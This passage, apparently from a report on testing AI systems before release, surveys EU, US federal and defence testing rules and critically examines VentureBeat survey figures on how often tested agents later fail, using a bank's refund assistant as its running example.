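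These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Providers will also need a plan for monitoring their systems after release. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the Commission must publish guidance on these plans by 2 September 2027. An assistant that only handles refunds probably isn't high-risk, but it could become so if the bank later let it assess callers' creditworthiness.

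The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 covers *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It gave federal agencies a year to introduce minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, impact assessments and continued monitoring. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to a private bank's call centre.

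Defence has older and stricter rules. Under a long-standing US statute, a major weapons programme must complete its initial operational testing before going beyond low-rate production. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and regression testing after changes to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features.

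NIST's guidance is voluntary, including its AI Risk Management Framework and the TEVV-Athlon draft. A bank has to follow it only if a contract or another rule requires it. The Singapore Consensus is also advisory, although it includes validated deployment among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

### How often tested systems fail in use

Kota writes that VentureBeat's surveys repeatedly find that roughly 42% to 52% of companies that test AI before release have, within a year, released an agent or feature that passed and later failed. The individual surveys vary more than this:

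| Survey in 2026 | Reported a failure after passing tests | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| June | 50% | All 157 respondents; failures that affected customers |
| July | Just under half | All organisations surveyed; failures that affected customers |
| August | 61% | Respondents whose organisations test before release; failures that affected customers |
| October | 42% | Respondents who test before release; about half of the failures reached customers |

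The July figure comes from a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. In June, 8% of respondents ran no tests before release, so the 50% is about 54% of those that did. Both the 54% and August's 61% are outside Kota's range.

If about half of October's failures reached customers, only around 21% of the respondents who tested had one that did, compared with 61% two months earlier. Companies are unlikely to have improved that quickly. The surveys more likely differed in their questions or respondents, so they don't show a trend.

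The samples are also small and self-selected. In June, VentureBeat surveyed organisations with at least 100 employees, and 64% of them had fewer than 2,500. Plumb describes the July and August respondents as separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. People who have had trouble with AI may be more likely to answer, but companies that don't check their agents' answers may have failures they don't know about. These biases work in opposite directions, and the published figures don't show which is larger.

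Even an accurate figure wouldn't be the chance that a particular release fails. A company that released ten features a year, each with a 7% chance of such a failure, would have a 52% chance of at least one. VentureBeat also counted incorrect outputs as failures. An assistant that handles 95.3% of 100,000 monthly calls correctly gets 4,700 wrong, so the bank would have to answer yes to the survey even if the assistant performed as the executive expected when she approved it.
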